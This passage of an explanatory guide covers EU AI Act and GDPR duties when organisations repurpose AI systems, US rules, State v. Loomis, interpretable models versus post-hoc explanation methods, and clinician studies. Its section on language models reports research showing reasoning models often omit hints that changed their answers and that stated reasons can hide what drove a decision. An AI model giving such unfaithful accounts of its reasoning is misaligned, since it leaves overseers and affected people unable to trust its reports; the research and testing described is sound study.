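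A maker is exempt from this duty to cooperate if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The adopter still becomes the provider, with all of a provider's duties, but has no right under Article 25(2) to the documents it needs to carry them out. Such a clause should end most plans unless the maker agrees to help anyway, so an adopter should look for one before spending money on tests.

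### A hiring tool used for promotions

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, describes a case that at first appears to be a change from low risk to high risk. A retailer buys a system that ranks job applicants for entry-level shop work. Later, its personnel department also uses the system to evaluate existing staff for promotion. The department feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, which the model was not trained on, and adds a feature that analyses videos recorded by candidates.

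The hiring tool was already high-risk, because recruitment is on the Annex III list, so Article 25(1)(c) doesn't apply. The relevant rule is Article 25(1)(b), on substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't foresee it in the original conformity assessment and it either changes the purpose the provider assessed or affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Promotion is a separate use on the list, and the new data and video feature may change how well the system works. CERRE therefore thinks the retailer has probably made a substantial modification, in which case the retailer would become the provider and the system would need a new conformity assessment. Under general EU product guidance, the retailer wouldn't have to repeat tests of anything the change didn't affect.

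The retailer seems to be in a better position than an adopter under Article 25(1)(c). The exception that lets a maker withhold its documentation is for systems that are "not to be changed into" high-risk ones. This system was high-risk from the start, so on that reading the vendor can't use the exception. But the Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces, which is a problem for the retailer if the video feature claims to read candidates' emotions.

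CERRE also describes smaller changes, and most of them have no clear answer.

| What the company does | Likely result under Article 25 |
|---|---|
| Uses the hiring tool for promotions, with new data and video analysis | Becomes the provider, under 25(1)(b) |
| Uses the tool for outside applicants to every kind of job | Unclear |
| Retrains it regularly on the latest year of applications | Unclear, but easier to defend if the first assessment planned for it |
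| Changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off in the vendor's settings | Unclear |
| Builds a tool that ranks CVs on top of a general-purpose chat system | Becomes the provider, under 25(1)(c) |
| Gives all staff a general-purpose assistant, which some use to summarise and compare CVs | Unclear |

The last two rows involve similar software and the same CVs. In the first, the company deliberately built a recruiting tool, while in the second, staff drifted into a high-risk use that nobody decided on, which is probably how many changes of purpose happen. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle some of these cases. Until then, an adopter should record what its staff are allowed to do with a general-purpose assistant, so that any change of purpose is at least deliberate.

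### What the Act requires once a system is high-risk

Article 13 requires the provider to give the adopter instructions that state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and how it was measured, the circumstances that create known risks, and the input data it needs. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give its performance for particular groups of people. These are largely the facts an adopter needs to compare the old task with the new one.

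Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the professionals overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Whether they do these things in practice is a separate question that requires evidence.

Article 26 applies to the adopter, which has to:

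- follow the provider's instructions
- give oversight to people with the training and authority to do it
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative
- monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months
- tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make decisions about them, or to help make them

Under Article 27, public bodies must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they first use most systems on the list. The 2026 amendments let them refer to an existing data protection assessment instead of repeating what it covers.

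Article 86 lets a person affected by a decision ask the adopter for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an Annex III system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies when the adopter bases the decision on the system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. On a plain reading, the agency would have to tell the woman in the earlier example that a model flagged her claim, what the case worker then checked, and which facts led to the suspension. It wouldn't have to show her the model's calculation.

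Most of these duties do not yet apply. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed Articles 6 to 27 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

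Article 86 isn't among the postponed articles, so formally it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them doesn't apply until December 2027. It is unclear how much anyone can use the right before then.

### What data protection law already requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, has applied since 2018, so an adopter has to comply with it even before the AI Act's later dates. Under Article 22, an organisation may not make a decision about a person that has legal or similarly significant effects by automated means alone, unless the person explicitly consents, a contract with the person makes it necessary, or a law authorises it and includes safeguards. Under Article 15, a person subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

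The EU Court of Justice explained what that phrase means in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet suggested that she might not pay. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment, and it claimed that the answer was a trade secret.

The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far different data about them would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret has to show it to the data protection authority or the court, which then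 weighs the company's interest against the person's.

The Court rejected a formula as an answer to the customer, although it might satisfy an auditor, so the two demands are separate. The Court also requires the explanation to describe what was actually done with the data, so a plausible account that doesn't match the model is not enough.

Article 22 may still apply when an employee approves each decision. In an earlier judgment, case C-634/21 (2023), the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. A benefits agency whose staff nearly always follow a fraud score could face the same argument.

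The GDPR also allows an organisation to use data for a new purpose only if that purpose is compatible with the original one, the person concerned consents, or a suitable law permits it. An adopter therefore has to justify the new use of the data as well as the new use of the model.

### American rules

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act, so the duties depend on the field.

In medicine, the most important rule about explanation determines which software the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets a 2016 law that excludes some software from the definition of a medical device. According to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, software qualifies for this exclusion only if, among other requirements, it lets health professionals independently review the basis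 for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations when treating a patient. According to another law firm, Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends telling these professionals the software's intended use, which patients it is for, what inputs it needs, and, in plain language, how its makers developed and validated the algorithm.

The professional also needs time to use that information. The FDA now says that software meant for time-critical decisions may fail this test, according to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026). Suppose a company sells software that suggests treatments for cancer doctors to discuss at a weekly meeting, and then offers it to emergency departments. Even if the screen and the supporting evidence are identical, an emergency doctor might have no time to read them, and the software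 could become a regulated device.

Covington notes that the FDA hasn't defined "time-critical". The National Law Review adds that the FDA will also consider how automated the software is, and that the term could cover many health care settings. The exemption covers only software used by professionals. A product that doesn't qualify isn't banned, but the FDA's medical device rules can apply to it.

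In 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other federal regulators replaced 2011 guidance for banks with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which addresses reuse directly. It warns that a sound, accurate model can still carry high risk if a bank misapplies it, and that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty. Under the guidance, a bank that extends a model's use should consider further analysis of the new use and its limits, and review whether its existing controls are adequate. A bank that buys a model should still validate it, even if the vendor won't reveal the code.

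SR 26-2 gives good advice but has little force, because regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, though they can still act on unsafe practices or broken laws. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI, so a single-purpose tool built on a large language model may fall outside it. It defines model risk as the chance of adverse financial consequences, which is a poor measure of the harm to a customer whose account the bank wrongly closes.

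Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or explain how to get them. Under Regulation B, it is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered. A retailer that starts using its marketing score to refuse store credit would therefore have to find out which factors determine that score.

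In circulars from 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau explained that the complexity of a lender's algorithm doesn't excuse the lender from its duty to give reasons. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check a circular's current status before citing it. The duty to give reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, so it doesn't depend on the circulars.

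Federal agencies have to follow M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Using an AI score as the main basis for stopping someone's benefits would fit this definition. Before using a high-impact system, an agency has to test it and write an impact assessment. It must also monitor the system, train its staff and, where appropriate, offer the people affected a human review and an appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive some of these requirements.

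American benefit claimants have an older protection too. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the government can't end welfare payments without first giving the recipient adequate notice of the reasons and a chance to contest them at a hearing. The rule applies however the government reached its decision, although the case did not involve computers. It rests on the constitutional guarantee of due process, which Houston's teachers also relied on when they challenged their secret ratings.

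### A secret score at sentencing

*State v. Loomis* shows how little explanation a court may accept. In 2013, police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, which rated him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison.

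Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. The company that made COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, so he couldn't check how it had weighed the facts about him. He also objected that the score described groups of people, when a sentence should be based on the individual, and that the score took his sex into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's appeal in 2016. It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. The first reason is weak, since someone can confirm that every input is correct and still not know whether the calculation makes sense. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

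The Wisconsin court did limit how judges can use COMPAS. They may not use it to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long, and they have to explain what other factors support the sentence. Every sentencing report that includes the scores must warn, among other things, that the method is secret, that nobody had yet validated the scores on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggested the scores might overstate the risk posed by minority offenders.

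Another warning is that COMPAS wasn't developed for sentencing. Its makers designed it to help prison and probation authorities with decisions such as treatment and supervision. Wisconsin's courts had used it for a task with much heavier consequences, and the state's highest court required a warning rather than evidence that the score was fit for that task. The warnings are instructions for the adopter, in this case the judge, and didn't give Loomis the reasons he had asked for.

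### Whether the duties are too heavy or too weak

Critics of the EU rules worry that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. CERRE argues that this could happen to a company whose staff use a general-purpose assistant to compare CVs, or to a university whose teachers use one to write exam questions. Companies might also stop improving their systems if each update could require a new assessment. CERRE suggests leaving routine updates alone and perhaps checking from time to time whether many small changes have added up to a large one. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in lighter duties, are among the members that supported or gave input to the paper's series.

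The EU itself partly agrees about the burden, having accepted in the 2026 amendments that compliance had proved harder than expected because the standards were late. A provider that follows these standards can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament keeps up to date. An agency that became a provider today would have to work out most of the requirements for itself, which could deter it from adopting a good system.

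In other ways, the rules seem too weak. Providers largely classify and assess their own systems, although authorities can check their work. CERRE notes that an adopter doesn't appear to have a direct duty to tell the original maker that it has changed a system's purpose, so the maker, who knows most about the system's limits, may never hear of the new use. The postponement also gives public authorities an incentive to start high-risk uses before December 2027. On the wording of the amended Act, an authority that does so may have until August 2030 to comply, while one that waits has to comply from the start.

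Explanation duties also don't require the decision to be right. A lender can truthfully list the four factors that counted most in a useless model. An applicant who receives those reasons may be able to correct a wrong figure in their file, but discovering that the model fails for a whole group takes an auditor with access to many cases.

The complaint about heavy duties is convincing for borderline uses such as summarising CVs, where the rules are unclear and the harm is often small. It is much less convincing for a use like suspending benefits, where most of what the Act requires is information a careful adopter would need anyway, such as test results, known failures and a check of the data. The maker's exception is reasonable, because a company shouldn't have to support a use it has ruled out. It becomes a loophole only if adopters go ahead without the documents and no authority stops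 them. The long delay is harder to defend, because people can lose their income over a bad score well before 2030.

### Classifying the benefits agency's plan

Suppose the invented benefits agency is in the EU and bought its reminder model from a supplier. The model's present use is hard to classify. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Sending a reminder does none of these things, so the model may well be outside the list.

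If an authority considered reminders part of evaluating a claim, the agency would have to look for an exemption. The European Commission suggests that software that flags incomplete visa applications so that staff can return them could be exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. But the agency's model also uses people's earlier claims to produce a score, which may amount to predicting how reliable they are with paperwork. That could be profiling, which rules out every exemption. A simple program that checks whether each required document is attached would avoid this problem.

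The proposed use is much easier to classify. The Commission describes a system that flags benefit applications for investigation if they show signs of fraud, and a case handler then decides whether the claim is fraudulent. The Commission considers this system high-risk because a flag can lead to further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. The agency therefore can't avoid the high-risk category by having staff approve each suspension, or even by using the score only to choose whom to investigate.

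The agency can't rely on the exception for detecting financial fraud, which appears nearby in the list, because it applies only to systems that assess people's creditworthiness.

The agency would become the provider however the reminder model is classified. If reminders are not a high-risk use, the new purpose triggers Article 25(1)(c). If they are, the change is very probably a substantial modification under Article 25(1)(b). If the agency had built the model itself, it would already have been the provider. The agency should also confirm that the plan isn't social scoring, which the Act bans, particularly if it wants to add data about claimants' lives that is unrelated to their claims.

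The agency should then ask the supplier in writing for the technical documentation, the known limitations and access for testing. If the contract clearly rules out high-risk uses, the supplier can refuse, and the agency would have to build and document a separate fraud model or drop the plan. Because the GDPR already applies, the agency also needs a legal basis for using the claims data to look for fraud, and a law that authorises any fully automated suspension.

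Finally, the agency has to ask whether it could give a true and relevant reason to the woman whose payments it stops. The present model can't provide one, because it predicts only whether a document is missing.

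## Choosing a form of explanation and testing whether it is true

Explaining a system's output does not make a missing document evidence of fraud. But if the system predicts what the decision requires, an adopter that owes people reasons has three options. It can replace the system with an interpretable model, whose full calculation a person can follow. It can keep the system and add post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the system gives its output. Or it can rely on evidence that the system performs well and give no reasons for individual cases.

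Relying on performance alone is reasonable for reminder letters, because a claimant who gets an unnecessary letter hardly needs to know why. Similarly, doctors prescribe some drugs that work in trials even though nobody knows how they work. But when an agency stops someone's payments, good performance on other people's claims is not a reason that the person can check or dispute.

### How interpretable models work

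A points score is the simplest kind. Suppose the benefits agency replaces its reminder model with a score that gives 3 points if the claimant's last claim lacked a document, 2 if the new form arrived late and 1 if the claimant has recently moved. The agency writes to anyone with 4 points or more. Developers often set the points by fitting a statistical model to past cases and rounding its weights to whole numbers. A claimant with 5 points for a late form and an earlier missing document can check both facts and see that filing on time would have left 3 points, too few to trigger the letter.

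A generalized additive model, or GAM, replaces the fixed points with a curve for each fact. The model adds up the heights of the curves on a scale called log-odds and converts the total into a probability:

log-odds = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

Here *b* is a baseline and each *f* is a curve the model has learned for one fact. The calculation for one claim might look like this.

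| Term | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|
| Baseline (30% of claims lack a document) | −0.85 |
| The form arrived 12 days late | +1.20 |
| One document was missing last year | +0.60 |
| The claimant has received benefits for six years | −0.20 |
| Total | +0.75, or a 68% chance |

Each extra point of log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The curve for lateness might be flat for three days and then rise steeply, which a single "late" box in a points score can't represent. Some facts matter mainly in combination, so a variant called GA2M adds terms for pairs of facts. A person can inspect each pair as a coloured grid.

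### The pneumonia study

The best-known case for readable models comes from a large research project in the mid-1990s, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The project tested whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home, using models that predicted each patient's chance of dying. It chose logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, even though a neural network had a higher AUROC on one dataset (0.86 against 0.77).

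The reason was a rule learned by another system, whose if-then rules were easier to read. The rule captured the asthma pattern mentioned earlier, in which pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of death, but only because hospitals had treated them intensively. The project's aim was to use the predictions to decide whom to admit. A hospital that followed them would have sent patients with asthma home without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

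An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the danger. Patients with asthma in the test data had also been treated more aggressively, so a model scored better if it learned to predict lower risk for them. The researchers were confident that the neural network had learned this too, and they knew several ways to correct it. They rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. For example, if hospitals also treated pregnant women with pneumonia more aggressively, the network might have recommended sending them home as well.

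Caruana and colleagues later trained a GA2M on 14,199 patients from the project, using 46 facts about each. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, nobody recognised the chest pain problem in the 1990s because the rule-based system hadn't learned a rule about it. The neural network had probably learned the pattern.

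An expert can repair a GA2M by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. The right value has to come from medical knowledge, because the data contains few patients with asthma who went without intensive care. The heart rate curve also had an odd shape, which led the researchers to find that 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero, the code for a rate that was normal or unmeasured.

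The readable models did about as well as the others. Random forests and LogitBoost combine so many decision trees that nobody can follow them.

| Model | AUROC, death from pneumonia | AUROC, return to hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |

In the slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) says that the pneumonia model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. The model accurately predicts what will happen to patients who get the usual care, which is what an insurer wants to know. Using the same model to decide whom to admit to hospital could kill people.

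People can read a model and still miss its faults. Doctors noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew, but they might have accepted a false pattern that sounded plausible. Faults are also harder to find in a large model. The model for predicting returns to hospital had 4,456 terms. For each of three patients, Caruana and colleagues showed only the six terms that added most to that patient's risk.

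### How post-hoc methods work

Suppose the agency's reminder model is a black box, and it gives these chances of a missing document depending on two facts.

| | Renewed claim | First claim |
|---|---|---|
| Filed on time | 20% | 30% |
| Filed late | 50% | 90% |

A woman making her first claim files late, and the model gives her 90%. The agency wants to know how much each fact contributed.

SHAP, one of the most widely used methods, starts from a reference and adds the facts of the case one at a time, in every possible order. Each fact's attribution is its average effect on the score across those orders. Real implementations average over many background cases, but this example uses a single reference claim, renewed and filed on time. Adding lateness first raises the score from 20% to 50%, or 30 points. Adding it second raises the score from 30% to 90%, or 60 points, so its attribution is 45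 points. The same calculation gives 25 points to the fact that this is a first claim. Together the attributions equal the 70-point difference between the woman's score and the reference.

LIME instead creates variants of the case, runs the model on them and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with variants closer to the original case counting for more. If a variant that differs in one fact counts half as much as the original, and one that differs in both counts a quarter as much, LIME gives 50 points to lateness and 30 to the first claim. Neither result is wrong, but the two methods measure slightly different things, so a reader who is told only "lateness: 45 points" also needs to know which method produced the number.

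A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the facts that would have changed the result, usually the smallest change a search can find. If the agency sends letters for scores of 60% or above, the woman would have avoided one by filing on time, which would have lowered her score to 30%. She would also have avoided one if this had been a renewal (50%), but she can't change that. Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running the model on the changed case. The method often finds several valid answers, so whoever chooses which one to give can choose the least embarrassing.

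For images, many methods produce a saliency map, which colours the parts of the picture that most influence the output. The simplest map uses the gradient, which is how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that adding explanations to a black box is the wrong approach when lives are at stake. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would be a readable model that could replace it, so any explanation of a real black box must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the original on 90% of cases, one person in ten gets a wrong explanation.

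Even an explanation that reproduces every output can give the wrong reasons. In American criminal records, age and criminal history are correlated with race. A simple model could therefore imitate a risk score by using race, even if the score never uses it. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it accused COMPAS of depending on race. A defendant would then get an alarming explanation that didn't describe how the score was calculated.

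Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. When data comes in tables with meaningful fields, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information, but Rudin reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest equally well. The simpler model also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of the COMPAS answers, more than half of the questionnaires will contain an error. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading the models to find and correct faults in the data.

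Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless the deployer can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicts that this rule would keep black boxes out of nearly all these decisions.

One reply is that some readable models are less accurate than complex ones. The gap between 0.86 and 0.77 on the pneumonia project's other dataset was large, although the comparison didn't include a modern GAM. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, 2025) accept that simpler models can perform worse and think adopters should weigh the loss case by case. Rudin's evidence also predates general-purpose models for tabular data, such as TabPFN. An adopter can settle the question for its own task by training a readable model and a complex one on the same cases and comparing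 their net benefit at the action threshold.

Interpretable models are harder to build for images, because a single pixel has no meaning by itself and a score that assigned points to pixels would not explain anything. Deep networks are also much more accurate on images than older methods. Rudin agrees that interpretability is harder to define here, but argues that developers can build some of it in without losing accuracy, for example by having the model compare a new case with known ones.

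Text raises a similar problem, but an adopter can sometimes divide the task. A language model could extract the rent from a tenancy agreement, a clerk could check the figure against the page, and a readable model could do the scoring. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a related method by Lyu and colleagues, in which a language model turns a question into a short program and a computer runs it. Anyone can inspect the program, but the method doesn't work for open-ended questions that can't be written as code.

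Rudin's rule seems right for benefit claims and other records that consist mostly of named fields. Under the rule, the deployer should try the readable option before ruling it out, and trying it takes little effort. The rule is less helpful for scans, where the readable alternative may not exist yet.

### Testing the methods themselves

A convincing explanation can have little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in two ways. First, they replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, until none of the learned weights were left. A saliency map that depends on what the model learned should change completely. Second, they trained a network to memorise training data with shuffled labels, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

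Maps from plain gradients and from a method called GradCAM changed when the researchers damaged the network, so these methods passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps looked nearly the same however bad the damage was. Their maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without any training. A doctor who sees a lung outlined might conclude that the network had examined the lung, even though any picture of a lung would produce that outline.

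Integrated Gradients, another popular method, gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers randomised many layers, but the positive and negative values in the map were no longer related to the original ones. Someone judging the maps by eye could easily have missed the change.

Passing these checks shows only that an explanation depends on the model, and the explanation may still mislead people about how the model would respond to a change. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the score and a reference score. It is linear if, when a model just adds up separate effects, each fact's attribution depends only on that fact's effect.

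Completeness can mislead. Suppose a model uses only the number of days a form is late. The average claim scores 30%, and so does a form that is five days late, but a form that is six days late scores 60%. The attributions must add up to the score minus the average, and lateness is the only input, so it gets an attribution of zero for the form that is five days late. A claimant who concluded that lateness didn't matter would be wrong, because one more day would double the score.

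Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such failures can be arranged for any case. Choose two ways a model could behave near the case, for example with the score rising as rent rises or falling as rent rises. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as neural networks generally are, some models of each kind will have exactly the same attribution. Someone who sees only the attribution therefore can't do better than guessing in the worst case. In symbols, any test that uses the attribution alone has:

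specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves equality, with 50% for each.

The theorem covers the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary networks. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then used each method's attributions to judge whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was especially sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did much better than chance on images.

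Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by changing the input many times and recording the output. In one of their examples, with ten features and a limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs would find over 90% of the cases where the model is sensitive, with no false alarms. A computer scoring short forms can easily do that many runs. An adopter that wants to know whether late filing affects a score should therefore change the filing date and compare the scores, even if it already has a SHAP chart.

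### The false hope objection

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. They recommend validating the model thoroughly instead, and warn against making explanations compulsory for AI in clinics.

Cinà and colleagues answer that this criticism applies mostly to images. If a map highlights a kidney, a doctor can't tell whether the network responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place. But if an explanation singles out a patient's glucose level, the doctor knows what that means and can judge whether it makes sense. They also argue that there is no need to choose between validation and explanation, because validation should happen anyway and an explanation can expose an implausible model before anyone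 spends money on a trial. They answer the objection that people misread explanations by saying that researchers misread p-values too, and that the remedy is training.

The reply about glucose is only partly convincing. A named field is easier to understand than a patch of pixels, but that doesn't make the attribution true, and Bilodeau and colleagues found failures in tabular data too. The point about validation is stronger. Validation did not catch the asthma rule, which came to light only in a readable model.

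The two sides disagree less about auditing. According to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of a talk by Ghassemi, explanations should be used to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. An auditor can compare explanations across thousands of cases and follow up anything odd with further tests, which a doctor with ten minutes for one patient can't do.

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

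Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether an explanation helps clinicians notice that a model is biased. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each saw descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

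The clinicians diagnosed some cases alone and others with an AI model's predictions. About half of them, chosen at random, also saw heat maps of the areas the model had used. For three of the cases, the researchers had deliberately made the model biased. One biased model gave a high chance of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows that model's heat map for a patient without pneumonia. It highlighted bones outside the lungs, and low bone density is a sign of age.

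| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss, and the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the true effect could be zero or a modest benefit. The clinicians judged written cases rather than treating patients, and the experiment tested only heat maps. Still, most of the loss remained even though these maps visibly highlighted the wrong part of the body, and a subtler bias would presumably be harder to spot.

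Two studies of accurate models also found that explanations didn't significantly improve users' accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding saliency maps raised it to 88.5%, but that further gain wasn't statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, AI support raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations raised their trust and confidence but not their accuracy, which is dangerous if the model later turns out to be wrong.

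Most of these experiments used images, so their results may not hold for records. But De Unánue and Sobrino cite a 2024 study by Amarasinghe and colleagues in which explanation methods that had looked useful in simplified tests showed no benefit in realistic ones. An adopter that relies on explanations as a safeguard should expect to have to prove that they work.

### When a language model gives its own reasons

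A single-purpose tool that runs on a language model can write an explanation of its answer, or show the reasoning it produced before answering. This text is easy to get and usually sounds sensible, but it is faithful only if it describes what actually led to the answer.

Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint made the difference, and a faithful account should mention it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. These models mentioned the hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. A model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

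Where an adopter looks also matters. Using a keyword search, Young found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. A case worker who reads only the answer would usually miss what influenced it. The measurements are also uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

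Other results are more encouraging. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than models that answer without reasoning first. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) asked other models to predict what a model would do in an altered case, with and without its explanation of the original one. Explanations from every model improved the predictions, and those from the best models corrected about a third of the wrong predictions, so stated reasons do contain real information.

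They can still fail on the decisions that matter most. In one example from that study, a model explained its choice about whether a car should swerve to avoid pedestrians. When the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, the model changed its choice, though nothing in its explanation suggested it would.

The rates differ so much between models and kinds of hint that an adopter can't assume any of them apply to the tool it plans to buy, particularly if the tool runs on a newer model. A stated reason is a good lead for an investigator, but an adopter shouldn't send it to a claimant as the true reason before testing it.

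### Three tests an adopter can run

**Planting a known shortcut** is one way to test explanations. The adopter, or the provider if only it can train the model, adds a meaningless field to a copy of the training data and trains a model on the result. For example, the field could mark 95% of the true cases and 5% of the others as "blue form". Switching the colour on some test cases should change their scores, which confirms that the model uses the shortcut. The adopter then counts how many explanations mention the colour. It does the same for a comparison model trained with colours assigned at random, whose explanations should hardly ever mention them.

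With a language model, the adopter can instead plant a sentence in the case file, such as a note that a colleague finds the claim suspicious. The adopter then selects the cases in which the sentence changed the output and counts how often the model's stated reasons mention it. If the explanations reveal what was planted, the method can detect shortcuts of that kind, though it may miss others.

The adopter can test the system's explanations by taking a few hundred flagged cases, changing only the fact that each explanation cites, and running the system again. It then repeats the test on the original cases, this time changing a fact that the explanation didn't cite. If changing the cited fact removes the flag in 70% of cases and changing another fact removes it in 10%, the explanations are informative. If the figures are 30% and 28%, they are close to worthless. The changed cases have to be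 possible, so a tester shouldn't create a first-time claimant with a history of missing documents. Two facts can also each be enough to trigger a flag, so that changing one leaves the flag in place. The tester should therefore record changes in the score and try changing facts in pairs.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) applies the same idea to language models by asking a model what change would alter its answer, then checking whether that change does. It also checks whether the model relied on the evidence that people consider relevant, since an explanation can faithfully report a bad reason. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that language models need extra care because the same input can produce different answers, and asking for an explanation may itself change the decision. The adopter should therefore run each case several times, both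 with and without the request for reasons.

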